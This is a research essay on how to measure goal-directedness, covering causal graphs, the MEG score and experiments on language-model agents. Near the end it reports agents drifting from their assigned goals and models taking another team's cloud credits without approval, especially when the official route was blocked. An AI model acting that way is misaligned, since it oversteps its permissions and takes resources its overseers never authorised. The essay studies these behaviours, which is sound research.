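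Yet the thermostat on its own passes the behavioural test of Ward and colleagues, because it turns off the heating when sunshine warms the room. Sunshine changes the temperature, which the thermostat measures. In the other test, the altered heater changes how switching it on affects the temperature, which the thermostat cannot learn. The thermostat therefore responds to whether its end has been achieved but not to whether its means still work. Someone who asks only whether it "has a goal" will miss this difference.

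In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, David Abel and colleagues argue that every judgment about agency depends on choices like these. They start from an account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to that goal. All four depend on how one describes the system:

- *Boundary.* Someone who feels their way with a stick could count the stick as part of the agent or as part of the surroundings.
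- *Source of action.* Whether a system originates its actions depends on which causal variables the modeller includes.
- *Goal.* A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees fits the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, and a rock fits the goal of rolling downhill. Some further principle has to rule out trivial goals.
- *Adaptation.* A program that always gives the same response to the same input is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if only a change in its rule counts.

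Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong. Whether one variable is a direct cause of another also depends on which variables are in the graph, but once a modeller has chosen them, experiments can show that an arrow is wrong. Similarly, once the boundary is around the thermostat alone, it is a fact that the thermostat doesn't adapt to the altered heater. Abel and colleagues also suggest that some frames may be better because they predict or explain more, but leave open how to choose between frames.

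### Is there a fact about what the mouse wants?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. They think such measurements show only how well a formal model fits a system. They mainly criticise a measure by MacDermott and colleagues, which scores how well we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it pursues a given goal, but several of their objections apply to any attempt to find goals.

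Behaviour in a single environment may not be enough to infer an agent's goal. If a maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good for finding cheese, so a mouse that is searching for it looks the same as one that is wandering. An experimenter can add cheese and see what the mouse does.

Another obstacle is that with two mice, each mouse's best choice may depend on the other's, and the calculations quickly become too long to carry out as games grow. Hammond and colleagues can represent this dependence with loops between policies, but large games are still hard to solve. This limits what researchers can measure in practice, especially for AI systems that interact with many people and with each other.

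Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that researchers can find goals by looking inside a system, because different mechanisms can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to identify the task from a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The classifiers did no better than chance. But a network's hidden units can be reordered without changing what it does, so its raw weights are a poor guide to its task. The classifiers' failure is therefore only weak evidence about whether a network's activity, or its response to interventions, would reveal its task.

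The hardest objection to reading means and ends off causal structure concerns how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Experiments can separate some of these possibilities, for example by swapping the cheese for another kind or feeding the mouse first. But there is always a finer description that the experiments haven't ruled out, such as wanting cheese only on weekdays.

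Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can still be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. The problem of fineness also arises outside the study of goals. An experiment can show that watering makes tomatoes grow without showing whether they would grow as well with rainwater as with tap water.

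## What do these graphs add when testing whether a system pursues goals?

A test for goals does not need most of a causal graph. It only has to check whether we predict a system's behaviour better by assuming it has a goal than by describing how it reacts. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) built such a test in *Agents and Devices* for a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons.

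The triangle counts as a device if it reacts only to the square in front of it and its own last move, for example by turning whenever it meets a wall. It counts as an agent if it heads for one of the balloons and usually takes a best step towards it. Let A be the average probability of the observed moves under the agent explanations, and D the average under the device explanations. If agent and device are equally likely at the start, the probability that the triangle is an agent is A / (A + D).

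When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, its path was more than 200 million times as likely under the device explanations as under the agent explanations. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was about 940 times as likely under the agent explanations. The agent explanations also fitted better when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the 36 it needed, because that balloon was hard to reach by simple reactions. On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The device explanations fitted this path better until Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals.

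To apply this test, we must know where each move leads so that we can work out the best steps, but we don't need to know which outcomes are steps towards others. All four candidate goals are places, and the triangle has to pass through a corridor to reach some of them. If we added the corridor's entrance as a fifth candidate, it would explain the first part of a path through the corridor as well as the balloon beyond the corridor does.

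### Comparing a system with an imperfect optimiser

*Measuring Goal-Directedness*, by MacDermott and colleagues, moves the comparison into a causal graph. The analyst starts with an ordinary graph, picks a variable that might be a decision, and adds a utility node as a hypothesis. The variable is goal-directed towards that utility to the extent that we can predict the variable by assuming it optimises the utility.

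Their example is a mouse that sees whether the cheese is on the left or the right and then picks a direction:

```
cheese's side ──→ direction ──→ gets cheese
      │                             ↑
      └─────────────────────────────┘
```

Clumsy agents can have goals too, but a single mistake would refute the prediction that the mouse always makes the best choice. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success the mouse could have. For each level, they take the policy with the highest entropy, meaning the most random policy that achieves that level on average. Its only regularities are those needed for that much success.

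Suppose a mouse can take four paths, two of which lead to cheese, and it always takes the same one of those two. The most random policy that always reaches the cheese takes each of those two paths half the time. We therefore give the mouse credit for avoiding the paths without cheese, but not for always taking the same good path, because a desire for cheese doesn't explain that preference.

The score is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a policy π and a utility function U, it is

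MEG_U(π) = max E_π[ Σ_D ( log π_max(D | pa_D) − log(1/n_D) ) ]

The sum runs over the decisions D, where n_D is the number of options at D and pa_D is what the agent observes. We choose π_max from the most random policies to make the score as high as possible. The first logarithm measures how well π_max predicts the actual choices, and the second measures how well guessing uniformly at random would predict them.

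For a single decision, the most random policies choose each option with probability proportional to exp(β × its expected utility). If β is 0, the choice is uniformly random, and as β grows, the policy gets closer to always choosing the best option.

Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, and that cheese is worth 1 and no cheese −1. The best-fitting policy also goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, which requires β = log 2. Using natural logarithms, the average log probability of its predictions is

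0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50

Guessing gives log 0.5 = −0.69, so the score is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0 + 0.69 = 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always goes right gets the cheese half the time but scores 0, because assuming that it wants cheese doesn't help us predict where it goes.

Allowing any value of β also makes the units of utility irrelevant. If β were fixed at 1, doubling all the utilities would improve the prediction for the perfect mouse from an average log probability of −0.13 to −0.018, even though the mouse would not want cheese any more than before.

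This version needs a utility function to test, but often we have only a vague suspicion, for instance that a recommender is trying to change its users' opinions in some direction. In the second version, the analyst specifies a whole class of utility functions and takes the highest score any of them achieves. In the third, the analyst names only some target variables, and the class contains every utility function that depends on them. If the target is whether the mouse gets cheese, there are effectively three functions to try, which assign higher utility to cheese, higher utility to no cheese, or equal utility to both.

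### Scores in CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and gets 10 points in the goal square at the top right, −10 on the cliff squares between the two corners, and −1 anywhere else. With probability 0.3, wind moves the agent one square further up than its chosen action would.

The first experiment mixed random moves into a good policy. As the share of random moves rose from 10 to 50 to 90 per cent, the score for the actual reward fell from 2.4 to 0.20 to about 0.01. The highest score for any reward that depends on the agent's square fell from 26.1 to 2.9 to 0.09. The gap between 2.4 and 26.1 is probably so large because these agents make mistakes as often beside the cliff as elsewhere, whereas the policies that MEG uses as predictions make mistakes less often when those mistakes lose more reward.

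In the second experiment, the agent always followed an optimal policy, but the goal region grew from one square to four:

| Squares in the goal region | Score for the actual reward | Best score found for any reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the actual reward mostly falls because more policies do well when the goal is larger, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming at it. The other score stays high because the agent heads for the nearest goal squares, so a reward for reaching only those squares predicts its route better than its actual reward does. In the first row, the best score found is lower than the score for the actual reward, which shows a limit of the search. The search adjusts a small neural network step by step and may stop before finding the best reward function.

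### Instruments that look like ends

MEG gives a means at least as high a score as its end whenever the means lies on every route between them. Let D be the decisions, T the target and S some other variables. If S blocks every path from D to T, so that D tells us nothing more about T once we know S, then

MEG_T(D) ≤ MEG_S(D)

The proof replaces the goal with an equivalent one. Suppose tomatoes grow with probability 0.9 in wet soil and 0.1 in dry soil, and growth is worth 10 to the gardener. We can define a second goal on which wet soil is worth 9 and dry soil 1. Every watering policy then has the same average value on both. The most random policy that achieves a given value is therefore also the same, so any prediction we can make from a desire for growth we can also make from a desire for wet soil. In general, the substitute utility is

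U_S(s) = Σ_t P(t | s) × U_T(t)

This works only if the probabilities P(t | s) don't depend on the policy, which is what the blocking condition guarantees.

MacDermott and colleagues call such an instrument a pseudo-terminal goal and point out that it lets an evaluator find evidence of long-term goals without waiting for the outcome. A system working towards something next week must also look goal-directed towards tomorrow's state of the world, as long as all its effects on the outcome pass through that state.

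The disadvantage is that the evaluator doesn't learn the system's final goals. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an AI assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may eat them as a means to something else, such as health. According to the paper, common methods of learning people's goals from their choices fail to separate these cases. The paper also describes a simple environment in which an agent that treats people's means as their ends brings about very bad outcomes.

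Side effects can also look like ends. Suppose the gardener and the potter both water every day without checking the weather. Both score 0.69 per day towards each of growth, wet soil and mud, because watering every day is the best policy for someone who wants any of these.

To separate them, we can add a bed of cactus seedlings that rot if anyone waters them, and tell both people about it. The gardener waters the tomatoes and leaves the cacti dry, while the potter waters both. If each bed accounts for half of the decisions, the average scores per decision are:

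| Possible goal | Gardener, tomatoes only | Potter, tomatoes only | Gardener, both beds | Potter, both beds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Wet soil | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Mud | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

The theorem no longer applies to the gardener. The kind of plant affects both watering and growth, so wet soil no longer blocks every path between them. The mouse's position is a similar case. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69 towards getting cheese but 0 towards being on the right, because it wants to be on different sides on different occasions.

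The cacti reverse the effect of wet soil on growth. Cutting that link, as the test for terminal edges does, would also distinguish the gardener from someone who wanted wet soil for itself. The potter still has equal scores for wet soil and mud, so separating the two would take another change, such as mending the leaky can on some days. The graph shows which variables block the paths to others, and so which links an experimenter has to change.

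An evaluator has to use one utility function for the old and new situations together, because calculating a new score after the change isn't enough. With the cacti alone, the gardener never waters, and this also scores 0.69 towards wet soil, because never watering is the best policy for someone who wants the soil dry.

### What a high or low score means

A system that does everything to avoid an outcome scores as high as one that does everything to achieve it, since both are equally predictable. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give a negative score to any policy that does worse than random. That would separate a cheese-loving mouse from a cheese-hating one if we knew which utility function to test. It wouldn't help much if the utility function were unknown, because the search could return the opposite function.

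The result also depends on the target the analyst chooses. If the target includes the system's own actions, any deterministic policy can get the maximum score, so measuring a chatbot's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would tell us very little. If the analyst leaves out the variable that the system's goal depends on, the score may be misleadingly low. A score of 0 can also mean that the system's actions make no difference to the target. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine replacing the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, so moving at random reaches it as well as any other policy.

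Finally, the score holds only for the situations sampled. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in the first move and so spend their time in different parts of a maze. The CoinRun agent that ran to the end of the level would presumably have scored highly for pursuing the coin on its training levels, where the coin was always at the end. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that scores taken under interventions might separate true goals from such coincidences, but leave this to later work. Even without interventions, the evaluator must be able to run other policies in the same environment, so records of what a system did are not enough.

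### Effort on a means

Tests that only measure success have trouble with incompetent agents. A weak chess program may lose every game while trying its best. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare how well a model does with how well it could do if it fully used its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (possible result − random result)

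One task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure them any number of times, but each measurement has a typical error of 10 per cent. Suppose that random pairs average 15 cm, that the model could reach 17 cm by measuring as carefully as it can, and that its towers average 16 cm. Its goal-directedness is then (16 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.5.

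To estimate how well the model could do, Everitt and colleagues give it each part of the task separately. They ask it only to find a block's height, then they record its errors and simulate the towers that a builder with those errors would produce. In other tasks, the model has to build two towers as close in height as possible, and they test separately how well it thinks of arrangements, evaluates them, chooses one and builds it.

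Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic attempted each task 30 times, with three, four and five blocks. Most didn't fully use their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, remarked that it should probably measure again, and then built a poor tower. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but not to the level its measuring ability allowed. The tests were run in March and April 2025, mostly on models from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems, but the method still applies.

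The breakdown into subtasks is a small means-ends diagram, and the estimate of the possible result depends on it. But the researchers drew it themselves, and the experiment doesn't test whether a model measures blocks in order to build the tower. The score also covers only the goal in the prompt. A model trained to finish quickly may be pursuing speed at the expense of the tower, and would get the same low score as a model with no goals.

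A means can also begin to replace the end. *Technical Report* (2025) studies how language-model agents drift from their assigned goals. The agents manage a portfolio of shares with an assigned goal, such as keeping emissions low, but pursue an instrumental goal for part of the simulation. The longer they pursued the instrumental goal, the more the goals they stated at the end differed from the assigned one. Some agents stated a mixture of the assigned and instrumental goals. This is evidence about what the agents say, but separate scores for drift in their behaviour also rose.

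### Making a means useless

Two experiments from 2026 test whether a model still takes a step when that step is no longer useful. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten models seven office-like tasks on a computer. In one task, a cloud service is about to slow down because its budget is too small. The official solution is to scale services down and request more money, and the shortcut is to take credits from another team without approval. Each model did every task three times in each of eight versions, for a total of 1,680 runs.

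Models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. In the baseline version, where the rules forbid the shortcut and the official route works, models took it in 4 of 210 runs. When the official route was blocked, the number rose to 37. Describing the task as critical made no difference.

The most relevant comparison is between two versions that both permit the shortcut, which helps complete the task in only one of them. Models took the shortcut in 17 of 210 runs when it was useful and 1 of 210 when it was useless, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. Since permission was the same in both versions, models seem to have taken the shortcut mainly because it was a means to finishing the task. If they had merely liked the action or taken it out of habit, they should have taken it about as often when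 it was useless.

The comparison by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues amounts to cutting the arrow from the shortcut to the completed task in a causal graph, though they didn't draw one. The experiment doesn't show whether a model is ultimately aiming to complete the task, to please the user or to do what training rewarded, since any of these aims would lead it to drop a useless shortcut. There were also few cases, and three of the seven tasks produced 85 per cent of them.

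Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, used a simpler setting in which the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigated mazes to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. They then removed the door, so the key was no longer a means to anything. The model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its inefficient moves were towards the key.

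The drop from 100 to 17 per cent is good evidence that the model mostly fetched the key to open the door. The remaining 17 per cent is harder to interpret. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games. In another maze with two equally short routes, the model took the one with a useless key about two thirds of the time. If the score had been based only on mazes with doors, the key would have counted as a goal, since the model always fetched it there.

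### Goals inside the network

Researchers who can examine a model's internal activity may not have to infer everything from its actions. Arghal and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to reconstruct the maze from GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity. The probes identified about 70 to 75 per cent of the squares correctly, but located the model and its goal only to within two squares on average.

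Unlike a comparison with the real maze, these reconstructed maps allow for an agent that pursues a goal on the basis of a false belief, like the gardener who waters dead seed. A step in the wrong direction may be a sensible step towards where the model represents the goal. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze, about 58 per cent on average were best moves on the reconstructed map. Some of these matches may be luck, because in an open maze two of the four directions are often equally good.

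It is less clear that the model uses these maps to choose its moves. Arghal and colleagues replaced the model's internal activity with activity from a maze in which they had moved the goal. The moves changed only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once. Replacing it in a single layer, at the places where the probes had read the map, had no effect. In a graph of the model's workings, the map might therefore be a side effect of the processing that chooses the move.

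Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) provide stronger causal evidence in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*. They gave the coding model Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B lists of two to four programming steps, such as checking whether any word in a list is a palindrome. They looked for the model's next step in its attention heads, which bring information from earlier in the text to the current word. From the output of 122 heads, they could get a correct description of the next step about 60 per cent of the time at the end of the previous line, and over 90 per cent once the model had indented the new line. Inserting the same output while the model was writing in a different programming language made it carry out that step in that language about 87 per cent of the time.

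According to Sen Sharma and colleagues, the model keeps rereading the list of steps and comparing it with the code so far. It doesn't seem to hold on to a single copy of its goal. They tested the rereading by changing what a wider set of 250 heads read in the list, and the model switched to the new step about 94 per cent of the time. They tested the comparison by changing the part of each head that determines what it looks for, so that the heads searched as though another step were already complete. The model then skipped that step about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for randomly chosen heads.

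Rajcic and Søgaard cite a similar finding in mice, whose brain cells tracked progress through a task, as a reason to doubt that a search for stored goals will succeed. In the coding model, however, researchers found a record of progress and a description of what comes next, and could change the model's behaviour by altering either.

The coding experiments didn't use a means-ends graph. The steps come from the prompt and are independent, so none is a means to the next. The heads carry the instruction to check for palindromes, but we can't tell from them whether anything depends on the result of that check. An experimenter could change the task so that the second step needs a list produced by the first, and then supply that list in advance. If the model had planned to write the first step only to make the second possible, the description of the first step should disappear from the heads.
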